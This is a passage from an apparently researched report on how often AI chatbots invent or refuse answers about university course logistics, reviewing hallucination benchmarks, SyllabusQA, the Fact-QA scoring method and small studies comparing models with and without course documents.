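| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
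| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54% | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 43% | 33% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 1.1 | At most 66% | Under 5% | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was not among the top three, which limits how accurate it can have been. The third-highest score was 64, and a model with a hallucination rate of 4% would exceed that if it answered more than about 66% of questions correctly.

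Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon are each asked 1,000 of these questions. Claude gets 790 right and 120 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 90, so it gives a wrong answer to 57% of the 210 questions it doesn't get right. Gemini gets at most 660 right. If it gets exactly 660, it answers only about 14 of the other 340 wrongly and declines or partly answers the rest. Claude is more accurate overall, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it is more likely than Gemini to give a wrong one.

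For published facts, many users would reasonably prefer Claude, which gives at least 130 more correct answers per thousand. But Claude's wider knowledge doesn't help with a midterm date from a private syllabus, which neither model can have learned. If the hallucination rates were the same for such dates, 100 students asking for one would get about 57 invented dates from Claude and 4 from Gemini.

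These rates may not carry over unchanged to questions about a specific university course. The test prompt says that declining is better than a wrong answer, which students don't usually add, so chatbots may invent more in ordinary use. But every question in the benchmark has a published answer, which a model may have partly learned, and a question that names no course may be easier to decline. The two rates also come from different sets of questions. Claude's covers only the 21% that the most accurate model on the list failed to answer correctly, while Gemini's includes many easier ones.

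The benchmark also leaves out the kind of fact that students ask about, such as a midterm date, which depends on one particular source. Jackson and colleagues discarded a question about the exact date the documentation for the programming language Python 3.13 was last modified, because its answer also depended on one particular source.

The table also helps explain how models have improved. Anthropic's most accurate model answered 31% of the questions wrongly in November 2025, and its successor answered 12% wrongly a year later, on a partly different set of questions. But the hallucination rate did not fall. The newer model makes fewer errors mainly because it can answer more questions correctly, which does not help with a date missing from its training data. Google's hallucination rate fell from 88% to 4%, and a change like that would help. The new question set probably explains little of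 this fall, because questions that nearly every model answers correctly hardly affect the hallucination rate.

A chatbot can have a low hallucination rate and still not be useful. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, came third in December with 8%, presumably because it declines most questions. General ability is also a poor predictor of how often a model hallucinates. Jackson and colleagues found that some models with strong overall scores hallucinated heavily, while the older Llama 3.1 405B hallucinated less than several more capable models.

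### What changes when the chatbot can search

These tests turn search off, but most general chatbots now have it. A chatbot with search is less likely to invent a wrong date and more likely to take one from a real page about something else.

Search helps only if the chatbot uses it. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with a poor sense of its own knowledge may use tools needlessly and ignore them when it needs them. A model that is confident about a familiar course title might answer without looking anything up, so results from tests without tools still matter for chatbots that have search.

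If the chatbot does search, it may find last year's syllabus and copy the old date accurately, such as November 13 for the biology midterm. November 13 was a Thursday in 2025 but is a Friday in 2026, so a student whose class meets on Tuesdays and Thursdays might notice the mistake, but only if the reply includes the weekday or the student checks a calendar. Asking the chatbot to quote the term and year from the page is a better safeguard.

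Another university's course is harder to rule out. Many institutions teach "Introduction to Psychology", and course codes such as PSYC 101 are nearly as common. Jackson and colleagues note that a model must understand context and acronyms to search efficiently, and a course code is an acronym that means different things on different campuses. Unless the question or the earlier conversation identifies the university, the search engine may return whichever page ranks highest. A follow-up question such as "And when is the second one?" is a poor search query because it doesn't name the course. *Marcel* (2025), a paper on a support chatbot for university applicants, found that follow-up questions often left out details from earlier messages, so the system retrieved irrelevant documents.

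If the current schedule is behind a login, the search tool may get only a sign-in form or the public catalogue page. The chatbot should then say that the schedule isn't publicly visible. It could instead take a date from the university's general exam calendar or invent one, and attach a link to the catalogue page. The link would show only that the course exists, but a hurried reader might take it as support for the date.

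Records from universities' own chatbots suggest that missing and outdated pages are common. Over two weeks, *Marcel* served 27 users in 40 conversations and declined several questions because its collection was incomplete or the university's website lacked the answer. Its developers use these refusals as a list of gaps to fill. The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) reports that some community college chatbots rely on campus web pages and hand-maintained lists of common questions, and make errors when these are out of date. The Santa Monica district has moved to a system that uses ChatGPT and draws its answers from the college's website. Staff no longer have to maintain a separate list of answers, but the chatbot's information can still be no more current than the website's.

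These institutional systems use a chosen set of pages. A general chatbot searches the whole web and can find pages for the wrong year or the wrong university.

### The nearest measured case

There appears to be no sound audit of current general chatbots on course dates or university deadlines. Daitx and Amar (2025) come closest in subject, measuring accuracy and unsupported claims in answers about admissions, visas, scholarships and eligibility for study abroad. Those questions concern institutions and governments rather than single courses. Both researchers also work for ApplyBoard, which runs a platform for students applying to study abroad.

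A test of chatbots on US voting logistics, such as registration deadlines, polling dates and required steps, is closer to a test on a specific university course. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of six models by a research group that works on extremism and disinformation, notes that election procedures differ between states, often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. Course rules vary in much the same way between universities, lecturers and terms.

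*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarizes a test that the consultancy Dewey Digital ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers asked popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, about 63 closely contested races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers with more than 1.5 million citations, but the error rates come from a sample of October's answers.

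In that sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained outdated or inaccurate information. In 5.9% of the answers, or a little over two in five of the faulty ones, the errors were serious enough to mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. An audit of course questions should also separate errors that could cause practical harm from those that could not.

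Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three voting answers, Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report on the test, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. This is more dangerous than giving deadlines that are too early, because voters who rely on them could register too late.

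Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to the NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The nonprofit responded that the ordinary web interface gave comparable results. Even allowing for this dispute, the ranking looks very different from that of AA-Omniscience, where Claude models lead. The products in the voting test may have run other versions of Claude, so the two rankings are not directly comparable. Still, a good score without tools doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will pick out the current page on the web.

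The test is less informative about refusals. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers also asked four questions in Spanish, and 32% of the answers about voting were "a refusal, an error or no answer", compared with 14% for the same questions in English (a figure separate from the 13.9% of faulty answers). The category combines refusals with technical failures, so neither figure is a refusal rate. The gap is still a reason for universities to test chatbots in more than one language, since international students may ask about deadlines in their own language.

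The 13.9% figure should not be applied to courses. Election offices publish their rules and news outlets repeat them, so a chatbot with search can usually reach a correct page. For a midterm date there may be no such page. This could raise the error rate, if the chatbot answers from an old syllabus, or the refusal rate, if it detects that nothing it found answers the question. The voting questions also concerned particular races and states, whereas a student may name neither the course nor the university. Finally, auditors and journalists check chatbots' answers about elections, and companies respond to their findings. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Companies are unlikely to do the same for the date of the second midterm in one biology course, because the only person who checks it may be the student who relied on it.

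## A question set built from real syllabuses

Anyone can use an election office's website to check a chatbot's answer about voting, but checking an answer about a course requires the syllabus and a reference answer. SyllabusQA, by Fernandez and colleagues, provides both. It is the first public set of questions and answers about course logistics based on real syllabuses. Fernandez and colleagues also tested models from 2023, some of them both with and without the syllabus. The models were Meta's LLaMA 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which always had the syllabus. The scores are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026, but the problems with measuring invented answers are the same.

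### How the set was made

The 63 syllabuses come from lecturers at 12 universities and cover 36 majors, from the sciences to business. They run from 2 to 27 pages, averaging 8, and many contain tables or schedules. The researchers replaced names with placeholders and removed private details such as login codes.

More than 200 paid online workers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, then wrote questions that students might ask, along with the answers. For each syllabus assigned to them, they wrote two questions of each of seven types. This produced 5,078 question-answer pairs.

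| Type | Pairs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 725 | "Is there a separate lab section for this class?" |
| One fact | 725 | "When are office hours?" |
| Several facts | 727 | "What software and applications are used in this class?" |
| One step of reasoning | 727 | "I have not yet taken Advanced Biology, can I still take this course?" |
| Several steps of reasoning | 727 | "Can I start the class six weeks in and get an A?" |
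| Summary | 727 | "Could you tell me how class participation grades are broken down?" |
| Unanswerable | 720 | "What technology is present in the classroom during lectures?" |

The reference answer to every unanswerable question is "No/insufficient information". About one in seven questions is unanswerable, but that share results from the instructions given to the workers and doesn't show how often students ask about something the syllabus doesn't cover. The workers had also just read the syllabus, unlike many students who ask a chatbot.

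Most of the published examples refer to "this course" or "this class" without naming it. A model given only the question can't tell which course it is about, so even having the syllabus in its training data would help little.

The researchers used 3,018 pairs from 39 syllabuses for training and 1,103 pairs from 13 other syllabuses for testing. They used the remaining 957 pairs, from 11 syllabuses, to check models during development.

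### A wrong date in nearly the right words

The usual automatic scores compare the wording of a reply with that of the reference answer. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the number of words in the reply gives a precision P, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives a recall R. The two are then combined:

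F1 = 2 × P × R/(P + R)

In Fernandez and colleagues' example, the reference is "The final exam is on Dec 14" and the chatbot replies "The final exam will be on Dec 15". The texts share five words in the same order, "the final exam on Dec", so P is 5/8, R is 5/7, and F1 is 0.67. A chatbot that replied "December 14" would be right, but it would score only 0.22 because its reply shares only "14" with the reference.

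For comparison, the researchers asked an experienced college instructor to answer about 20% of the test questions from the syllabuses. The instructor's answers had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.419 against the online workers' answers. The wrong exam date therefore scores well above the usual agreement between two people who have read the syllabus.

ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight, so the wrong date counts as only one wrong word out of eight, even though it would make the student miss the exam. BERTScore, a newer measure that compares words by their meaning in context, does not help much here because "14" and "15" are used in very similar ways.

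### Counting facts instead of words

To measure accuracy, Fernandez and colleagues developed Fact-QA, which uses GPT-4 as a judge. It adapts FActScore, an earlier measure that splits a text into single facts and looks each one up in a source such as Wikipedia. Fact-QA compares the facts with the reference answer instead:

1. GPT-4 receives the question and two answers, labeled only "Answer 1" and "Answer 2", so the labels don't reveal which one came from a chatbot.
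2. It lists every separate claim in Answer 1. A statement that there is no information counts as one claim.
3. It decides which of these claims Answer 2 supports.
4. It reports the supported claims as a fraction of all the claims in Answer 1.
5. The researchers swap the two answers and repeat the procedure.

The fraction is the fact precision when the chatbot's reply is Answer 1, and the fact recall when the reference is Answer 1. The same F1 formula combines them.

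The answer "The final exam will be on Dec 15" scores 0 on both fact precision and fact recall because its only claim contradicts the reference, while "December 14" scores 1 on both.

Giving GPT-4 the whole syllabus each time would have been a more direct check, but it would have cost too much. The researchers compared the two methods on a tenth of the test questions, and the scores correlated fairly well, at 0.82 for precision and 0.74 for recall.

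### An invented grading breakdown

The system with the best overall Fact-QA score, apart from the human instructor, was a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model. The researchers had fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on the 3,018 training pairs. For each question it received the five passages of the syllabus that best matched the question's keywords, and it wrote out the question type and sometimes its reasoning before answering. When asked for one course's grading breakdown, it gave four components:

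| Component | Model's reply | Reference answer | Supported? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exams | 30% | 40% | No |
| Attendance | 20% | 10% | No |
| Case analysis | 25% | Not listed | No |
| Group project | 25% | 20% | No |
| Discussion | Not listed | 10% | – |
| Assignments | Not listed | 20% | – |

If each weight counts as one claim, fact precision is 0 out of 4 and fact recall is 0 out of 5. Both columns add up to 100%, so a student can't tell from the reply alone that it is wrong. A student who gets 60% on the exams and 90% on everything else would have a course grade of 81% under the invented weights, but 78% under the real ones.

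Retrieval did not prevent this error. The fuller version of the reply calls the last component "Social Venture Profile", and the real course had a social venture pitch, so the model had probably received text from the right syllabus, but that text may not have included the grading table. When the researchers ran a keyword search on the same question, the top result was a passage about extra credit for taking part in research. That search used shorter passages than the model received, so it doesn't settle whether the model lacked the grade weights or misread them. A university would need to know which happened, because better search would help only if the weights were missing.

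### Scores with and without the syllabus

The table gives the average scores on the test questions, with and without the syllabus. To save money, the researchers scored GPT-4, the instructor and the plain keyword search on only 20% of the test set.

| Who or what answered | Precision, without | Precision, with | Recall, without | Recall, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.131 | 0.228 | 0.323 | 0.620 |
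| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.132 | 0.224 | 0.353 | 0.635 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.129 | 0.261 | 0.322 | 0.661 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.312 | 0.579 | 0.253 | 0.524 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, fine-tuned | 0.312 | 0.602 | 0.273 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4 | Not tested | 0.456 | Not tested | 0.728 |
| Top keyword search result | – | 0.227 | – | 0.324 |
| Instructor | – | 0.707 | – | 0.664 |

Giving LLaMA-2-70B passages from the syllabus roughly doubled its fact precision, from 0.129 to 0.261, and its fact recall, from 0.322 to 0.661. Without the syllabus, model size made almost no difference. The largest model did no better than the smallest, despite having ten times as many parameters, as one would expect if the missing facts were never available to either.

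About seven in eight of the claims that LLaMA-2-70B made without the syllabus had no support in the reference. This is not a fabrication rate, because unsupported claims include generic advice and true details that the reference leaves out. The top keyword search result is copied from the syllabus, so it can't be fabricated, yet its precision is only 0.227.

The instruction to the LLaMA models probably also encouraged guessing. It read "You are a teaching assistant. Answer questions from students on course logistics." with no mention that the syllabus was missing or that the model could decline. GPT-4, which had the syllabus, was told to reply "No/insufficient information" if the answer wasn't there.

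### How a model without the syllabus gets a third of the facts

LLaMA-2-70B could earn part of its 0.322 fact recall without any information from the syllabuses. One question in seven has a yes-or-no answer, which a blind guess gets right about half the time. Another one in seven is unanswerable, so any reply that says the model lacks the information matches the reference.

Suppose the model got half of the questions in each of these two groups right. Together they would contribute 0.14 to the average recall. To reach 0.322, the model would then need only a quarter of the facts in the other questions. (This split is an illustration, since Fernandez and colleagues don't break down these models' scores by question type.)

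Many of those facts are easy to guess because courses resemble one another. Three of the reference answers are that the course carries three credits, that the required reading is on Moodle (a widely used learning management system), and that a sick student should contact the teaching assistant. A long reply that lists several usual arrangements will often include the right one. That raises recall even if the other items are wrong, but each wrong item lowers precision. A student reading the list can't tell which item is correct.

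If a university's chatbot gets 35% of the facts right on a set of course questions, it may have been able to get much of that score without reading any course documents. The university should also test the chatbot on the same questions without the documents and report the difference between the two scores.

Another remedy is to remove the questions that a model can answer unaided. Ray, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *EduVidQA* for questions about computer science lectures. They gave GPT-4o the questions without the lecture and discarded those it answered well enough, which reduced the set from 6,546 to 4,982. Their questions are about subject matter rather than course logistics, but the same filter would work for syllabuses. It would remove "How many credits does this course provide?" for a typical three-credit course and keep most questions about exam dates.

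### What fine-tuning on other courses adds

Fine-tuning used 39 syllabuses, none of which appears in the test. Even without the test syllabuses, it raised the 13-billion-parameter model's fact precision from 0.132 to 0.312, but it lowered recall from 0.353 to 0.273.

Fine-tuning can't have taught the model the dates and weights of courses it had never seen. It could have taught the model to answer briefly, as the online workers did, to reply "No/insufficient information" to some questions, and to learn what is typical, such as three credits for a course. Shorter replies contain fewer unsupported claims and fewer correct guesses, which fits the rise in precision and the fall in recall.

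As a result, the fine-tuned model without the syllabus has higher precision than the untuned LLaMA-2-70B with it (0.312 against 0.261). Someone who looked only at precision would choose the model that had no information about the course. Recall makes the difference clear, at 0.273 for the fine-tuned model and 0.661 for LLaMA-2-70B with the syllabus.

Text similarity is even more misleading. ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a reply's wording matches the reference answer, was 0.260 for GPT-4 with the syllabus and 0.269 for the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model without it. But GPT-4's replies contained 73% of the reference facts, while the other model's contained 27%.

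Fine-tuning helped most when combined with retrieval, where it raised the smaller model's precision from 0.224 to 0.602 and lowered recall only slightly. The fine-tuned model with retrieval matched the instructor in wording (0.429 against 0.419 on ROUGE-L) but was still about ten points behind on fact precision. A student who judges such a chatbot by whether it sounds like the teaching staff would trust it too much.

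### Questions that the syllabus doesn't answer

On unanswerable questions, GPT-4 had a Fact-QA F1 score of 0.416, even though it had the file and was explicitly told to decline such questions. The fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B with retrieval scored 0.787, and the instructor scored 0.720. GPT-4's score is based on only about 40 questions, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

One of GPT-4's errors shows how a document can lead to a false answer. The question asked for the required reading, which the syllabus did not specify, according to the reference answer. GPT-4 listed four reference books and, in one sentence, called them both required reading and additional references for students who wanted to know more. It seems to have found real titles but wrongly called them required, which could lead a student to spend a few hundred dollars on them.

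The smaller model's advantage comes partly from being trained for the test. One in seven of its training examples had the answer "No/insufficient information", so its training included hundreds of questions that online workers had deliberately made unanswerable. It may have learned to recognize that kind of question. When the researchers had a version of the model name the question type first, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 14% for a random guess among seven types. Students don't try to write unanswerable questions, so the model might do worse on theirs.

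It also invented an answer to one question and refused to answer another that was answerable. When asked which technology was in the classroom, it described Zoom, a projector and a screen, although the reference says there was no information. When asked how many points the final was worth, it replied that there was no information, but the answer was 200. GPT-4 also declined at least one answerable question, about whether students needed to know programming. Fernandez and colleagues don't report refusal rates, so it's unclear how much of the smaller model's 0.787 comes from declining more often in general.

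### Errors in the judge and the reference answers

The researchers checked GPT-4's judgments on 5% of the test set. They found 78% correct, 15% partly flawed and 7% poor. These were judgments of the instructor's answers. GPT-4's error rate could be higher on chatbot replies, which tend to be longer and vaguer.

Some of its mistakes were simple. It accepted the claim that a grade would be zero because the other answer said the grade would suffer. It treated 87% and 26/30 as different, though they are about the same. It also sometimes split one sentence into three or more claims, which exaggerates a single error.

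The reference answers have faults too. An independent expert checked a tenth of the test set against the syllabuses and found that 82% of the answers were fully supported and relevant, and 77% were complete. In one case, the reference answer is that the syllabus gives no information about the punishment for academic dishonesty, but a long paragraph near the end of the syllabus mentions sanctions. A chatbot that found the paragraph would lose points for it. Some of GPT-4's apparent failures on unanswerable questions may come from similar errors in the reference answers.

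Other faults are in the syllabuses themselves. One lists times for the help sessions but says elsewhere that they are still to be decided. No reply about the times can be fully right, and the best one would point out the contradiction.

Such problems make a perfect score unattainable, so the instructor's precision of 0.707 and recall of 0.664 are a more realistic standard. A lecturer answering questions about their own course would probably score higher.

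### Why the measure is poor at scoring refusals

The judge often treated "No/insufficient information" as a plain "No". A chatbot asked "Are there any prerequisites for this course?" could then get full marks for saying there are none, even when the syllabus doesn't support that answer.

A helpful refusal can also score worse than a bare one. Suppose a chatbot replies to an unanswerable question, "The syllabus doesn't say. Ask your instructor." The reply contains two claims and the reference supports only one, so precision is 1/2. Without the advice to ask the instructor, it would be 1.

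The more serious problem is that an honest refusal to an answerable question scores the same as an invented answer. If a model has no syllabus, the honest reply to "When is the final exam?" is that it can't tell. The reference, "Dec 14", does not support this reply, so it scores 0, as does an invented "Dec 15". Fact-QA treats claims that the reference contradicts the same as claims it doesn't mention, and Fernandez and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for contradictions.

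A program that answered every test question with "No/insufficient information" would be right on the 14% that are unanswerable, so its precision, recall and F1 would all be about 0.14, assuming the judge made no mistakes. LLaMA-2-70B without the syllabus has a precision of 0.129 and an F1 of 0.184. It ranks above the program on F1 even though it guesses and the program would never mislead a student about an exam date. Kalai and colleagues describe this incentive to guess in general tests, and here it appears in a measure designed to detect hallucinations.

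SyllabusQA gave GPT-4 the syllabus every time, so it lacks the result that matters most for a student who opens a capable chatbot and attaches nothing. Without the syllabus, GPT-4 might have declined most of the questions or invented more convincing answers than LLaMA 2 did, and the published scores don't show which. A useful rerun would ask current chatbots the test questions without documents, once with an instruction that allows them to decline and once without it, and would count fabricated answers, refusals and generic answers separately.

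### Results from newer models

There appear to be no published SyllabusQA scores for the leading chatbots of 2025 or 2026. The newer results are for small models that a university could run on its own computers.

In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) included 957 SyllabusQA questions in a larger test. They put passages from all the syllabuses into one collection and added the course name to each question and passage. The software therefore had to find the right course as well as the right passage, as a university-wide chatbot must. Another language model judged whether each reply was correct.

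Without documents, the models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model from 2024, scored 0.40 without documents but less than 0.30 when the software searched the collection by meaning. It reached 0.61 when the software searched by keyword and a second model re-sorted the results. Mistral-7B, a French model of similar size, showed a similar difference, scoring 0.34 with search by meaning and 0.60 with re-sorted keyword search.

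The likely reason is that passages about grading are similar in meaning across courses, while a course code is an exact string that keyword search can match. Misrahi and colleagues warn that a question about how CS-101 is graded may bring up passages about how other courses are graded. The model then receives real grading weights from the wrong syllabus, which may be worse than giving it no passage at all. Restricting the search to the student's own course, as the SyllabusQA researchers did, avoids this.

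The measured effect of retrieval by meaning also depends on which model judges the replies. When SOLAR-10.7B, a small model, judged Llama-3-8B's replies, retrieval lowered the score from 0.40 to 0.26. When the much larger Llama-3.1-70B judged what appear to be the same replies, the score barely changed, from 0.304 to 0.313.

Syllabus questions were also hard in another retrieval test that year. *Provence* (2025) presents a method for cutting irrelevant sentences from retrieved passages. It reports scores of 52.9 out of 100 on SyllabusQA and 80.7 on a set of biomedical questions when the passages were left whole. Cutting about three quarters of the text lowered the SyllabusQA score to between 48 and 51.

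Current chatbots would probably do much better than any of these systems when given the syllabus. The longest syllabus in the set has about 20,000 tokens, the word pieces that models process. A current chatbot can read all of it at once, so it wouldn't need a search that may miss the grading table. Scores without the syllabus would be harder to interpret because SyllabusQA has been public since 2024, and newer models may have seen its questions and answers in training. A new test should use syllabuses written after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

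## Experiments with the same model, with and without the course documents

Fernandez and colleagues showed that giving a model the syllabus improves its score on questions about a course, but they score an honest refusal and an invented date equally, as zero. Three smaller university studies also compare a model with and without documents, and they show more about how it responds without them. One model refused almost every question, while the other two often answered anyway.

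In this kind of experiment, researchers ask one model the same questions with and without passages from the course documents, and try to keep everything else the same. The model, its settings, the questions and the scoring are easy to hold constant, but the prompt is not. A prompt written for retrieval usually tells the model to answer from the passages that follow, which makes no sense once the passages are removed. Leaving that instruction in may confuse the model or make it more likely to refuse, while rewriting it means that both the passages and the prompt have changed. A third run, in which the prompt tells the model that it has no documents, would separate the two effects, but none of the three studies reports one.

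### Syllabot: 70 refusals in 75 questions

Feng Li and Yoritaka Iwata built Syllabot to help students at a Japanese university choose courses. In *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection*, they split the syllabuses of 97 courses into passages at the section headings. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write 100 test questions, 75 of them based on particular passages, so the researchers knew where each of those answers was. The other 25 had no answer in any syllabus. They used a much weaker model, RakutenAI-7B-instruct, to answer the questions. It is a Japanese and English model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers ran it locally to protect student data.

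Without any syllabus text, this model refused 70 of the 75 answerable questions (93.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 97%). The interval accounts only for sampling error among questions like these, not for the difference between questions that GPT-5.5 derives from a syllabus and questions that students ask.

Li and Iwata don't describe the other five replies, which could be inventions, lucky guesses or generic advice. At worst, the model invented five answers in 75. That is surprisingly few for a small model, and the prompt may explain it. Li and Iwata designed Syllabot to answer only from the retrieved passages, but they don't print the Japanese prompt. If the prompt restricted the model to those passages, a model without any could follow it only by refusing. The 93.3% would then measure how well the model follows an instruction that students don't give when they type the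 same question into an ordinary chatbot.

The study also leaves two of the four possible comparisons empty:

| Questions | Refusals without documents | Refusals with retrieved passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 answerable | 93.3% | Not reported |
| 25 unanswerable | Not tested | Generally fewer as the number of passages rose |

The empty cell in the first row matters most, because it would show how many of the 70 refusals became answers once the model had the syllabus. Li and Iwata do report that the answers' agreement with the retrieved passages was fairly stable at first and fell once the model received more than ten passages.

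The model refused fewer of the unanswerable questions as the software gave it more passages. Li and Iwata suggest that some of the extra passages looked relevant without containing the answer. With 25 questions, each one counts for four percentage points, so small changes could be due to chance. The decline also differed between search methods. Supplying more passages makes the search less likely to miss the grading table, but it also gives the model more material for answering questions that the syllabus doesn't settle.

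### Cakar: a model that answered anyway

Cakar (2026), in *GPT-only vs. GPT with RAG*, ran a similar comparison at DHBW Heidenheim, a German university whose students alternate between study and work at a company. Cakar used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and wrote 90 questions, 30 from each of three documents: the flyers for the business informatics and computer science programs, and the business informatics module handbook, which describes the individual courses. Each set of 30 had ten easy, ten medium and ten difficult questions. The easy ones asked for facts such as the program's length or number of credits.

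The table gives the F1 scores against the reference answers. Three program directors also rated the replies for the business informatics flyer, without knowing which version had produced them.

| Source and difficulty | F1 without documents | F1 with documents | Directors' rating without | Directors' rating with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business informatics flyer, easy | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
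| Same, medium | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Same, difficult | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Computer science flyer, medium | 0.66 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Same, difficult | 0.59 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Module handbook, easy | 0.62 | 0.97 | – | – |
| Same, medium | 0.58 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Same, difficult | 0.52 | 0.88 | – | – |

The documents helped most with the handbook, which contains the most specific information. On the business informatics flyer, the model's F1 score was higher without them. Cakar attributes this to the amount of common knowledge in the flyer. One of the sample questions, about the advantages of alternating between theory and practice, supports this explanation because anyone could answer it for any program of this type. The model replied that students apply theory directly in practice and so learn more successfully.

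The directors disagreed with F1 on the easy questions, where they clearly preferred the answers based on the flyer. On the medium and difficult questions they saw almost no difference. (They scored replies from 0 to 2, and the averages look low for answers that, according to Cakar, often got a 2, so Cakar may have rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.)

Another sample question shows that an uninformative answer can still get a moderate F1 score. Asked which field of study secure software belongs to, the model without documents replied, "The development of secure software is usually part of the degree program." With documents, it replied, "The Software Engineering course provides instruction on the development of secure software." Each reply has 12 words, and they share six. If the second were the reference answer, the first would have a word-overlap F1 of 0.5, although it names no field and mostly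 repeats the question. An F1 of 0.52 on the handbook therefore doesn't mean that the model could supply half of the handbook's information.

Cakar didn't count refusals, but the scores limit how many there could have been. A reply of "I don't know" shares almost no words with a reference answer, so its F1 is close to zero. The average F1 without documents is 0.64 across the 80 questions in the table, so the model could have refused at most about 36% of them, even if every other reply were perfect. The real figure is probably much lower, since few replies would have been perfect. One director wrote that "GPT alone guessed too much", and another that it tended to generalize. The second comment fits the sample replies better, because they are generic rather than invented.

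*Answering Students' Questions on Course Forums Using Multiple Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that models without the course content answered in very general terms that didn't reflect what the institution taught.

### Why one model refused and the other didn't

RakutenAI-7B refused at least 85% of the time, even at the low end of the confidence interval, while GPT-3.5 Turbo refused at most about a third of the time. This gap is too large to be due to chance. But the two studies used different models, languages and questions, and probably different prompts, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the gap.

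How often a chatbot abstains can depend heavily on the model. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on the same multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Two OpenAI models, listed as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra, almost never abstained. The Gemini models abstained on about 6% of the questions, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and another OpenAI model, ChatGPT Astra, on 63%. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, abstentions rose by only five percentage points on average. The models seem to differ mainly in how readily they answer at all, and much less in how well they detect that the right answer is missing.

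A small model doesn't necessarily refuse, either. In *Aurora*, Lugones, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model the same size as Syllabot's, on 20 requests for academic advice, such as which courses to take next semester. The student profiles were invented, but the program data came from a university's catalog. Without that catalog, the model frequently proposed courses that didn't exist or that the student wasn't eligible to take, and its accuracy in naming the right courses was close to zero.

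Yet its answers scored 0.68 for similarity in meaning to those of two senior students acting as advisers, compared with 0.93 for the full system. As with F1, a reply can raise its score by sounding like good advice, even if almost nothing in it is correct.

In Aurora's comparison, the model without the catalog lacks more than documents. The full system selects eligible courses from a database and checks prerequisites with a rule-based program before the model writes an answer. Its prompt also tells the model to reply with a fixed code if it lacks the necessary data. Lugones and colleagues don't say whether the model without the catalog also received that instruction, so its invented answers could mean that it often failed to follow the instruction or that it was never told to refuse.

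The effect of the prompt is just as uncertain in Cakar's study. Both versions of the model received the same instructions to use the "retrieved context" and to say so if they didn't know the answer. The version without documents never received any context, which gave it a good reason to refuse, but it apparently answered most questions anyway. Cakar never varied the prompt, so the study can't show whether a more accurate one, such as "You have no documents about this university", would have led to more refusals.

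Cakar's results are more informative about how generic the questions were, since the model and prompt stayed the same across the three documents. Without access to the documents, the model's F1 score was 0.10 to 0.16 lower for the handbook than for the business informatics flyer, depending on the difficulty. The model matched the reference less closely when the questions were more specific to the university, but F1 can't show whether it refused more questions or got more wrong.

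Neither study isolates the effect of language, because neither repeated its test in a second one. Li and Iwata wrote their prompt and questions in Japanese, while Cakar prints an English prompt. Testing both models on both sets of questions, in two languages and with two prompts, would take 16 runs and about 1,300 replies, a small experiment by current standards.

The questions in all three studies are also mostly about programs, course content and course choice. A question about a midterm date is harder to answer in general terms, so a model without the course documents has fewer alternatives to refusing or inventing a date.

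### Are insufficient passages worse than none?

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context*, a study from Google and two universities, that retrieval can lead a model to answer when it should refuse, even though a university that adds retrieval expects fewer invented answers.

They call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. Last year's syllabus would be sufficient for a question about the midterm, as long as nothing in it revealed the year. A page that says only "There are two midterms" would be insufficient. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort passages this way, and it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases.

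Three leading models of 2024 refused to answer less often when they had passages to draw on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Fewer refusals can be an improvement, since many of the passages contained the answer, but wrong answers may have risen as well.

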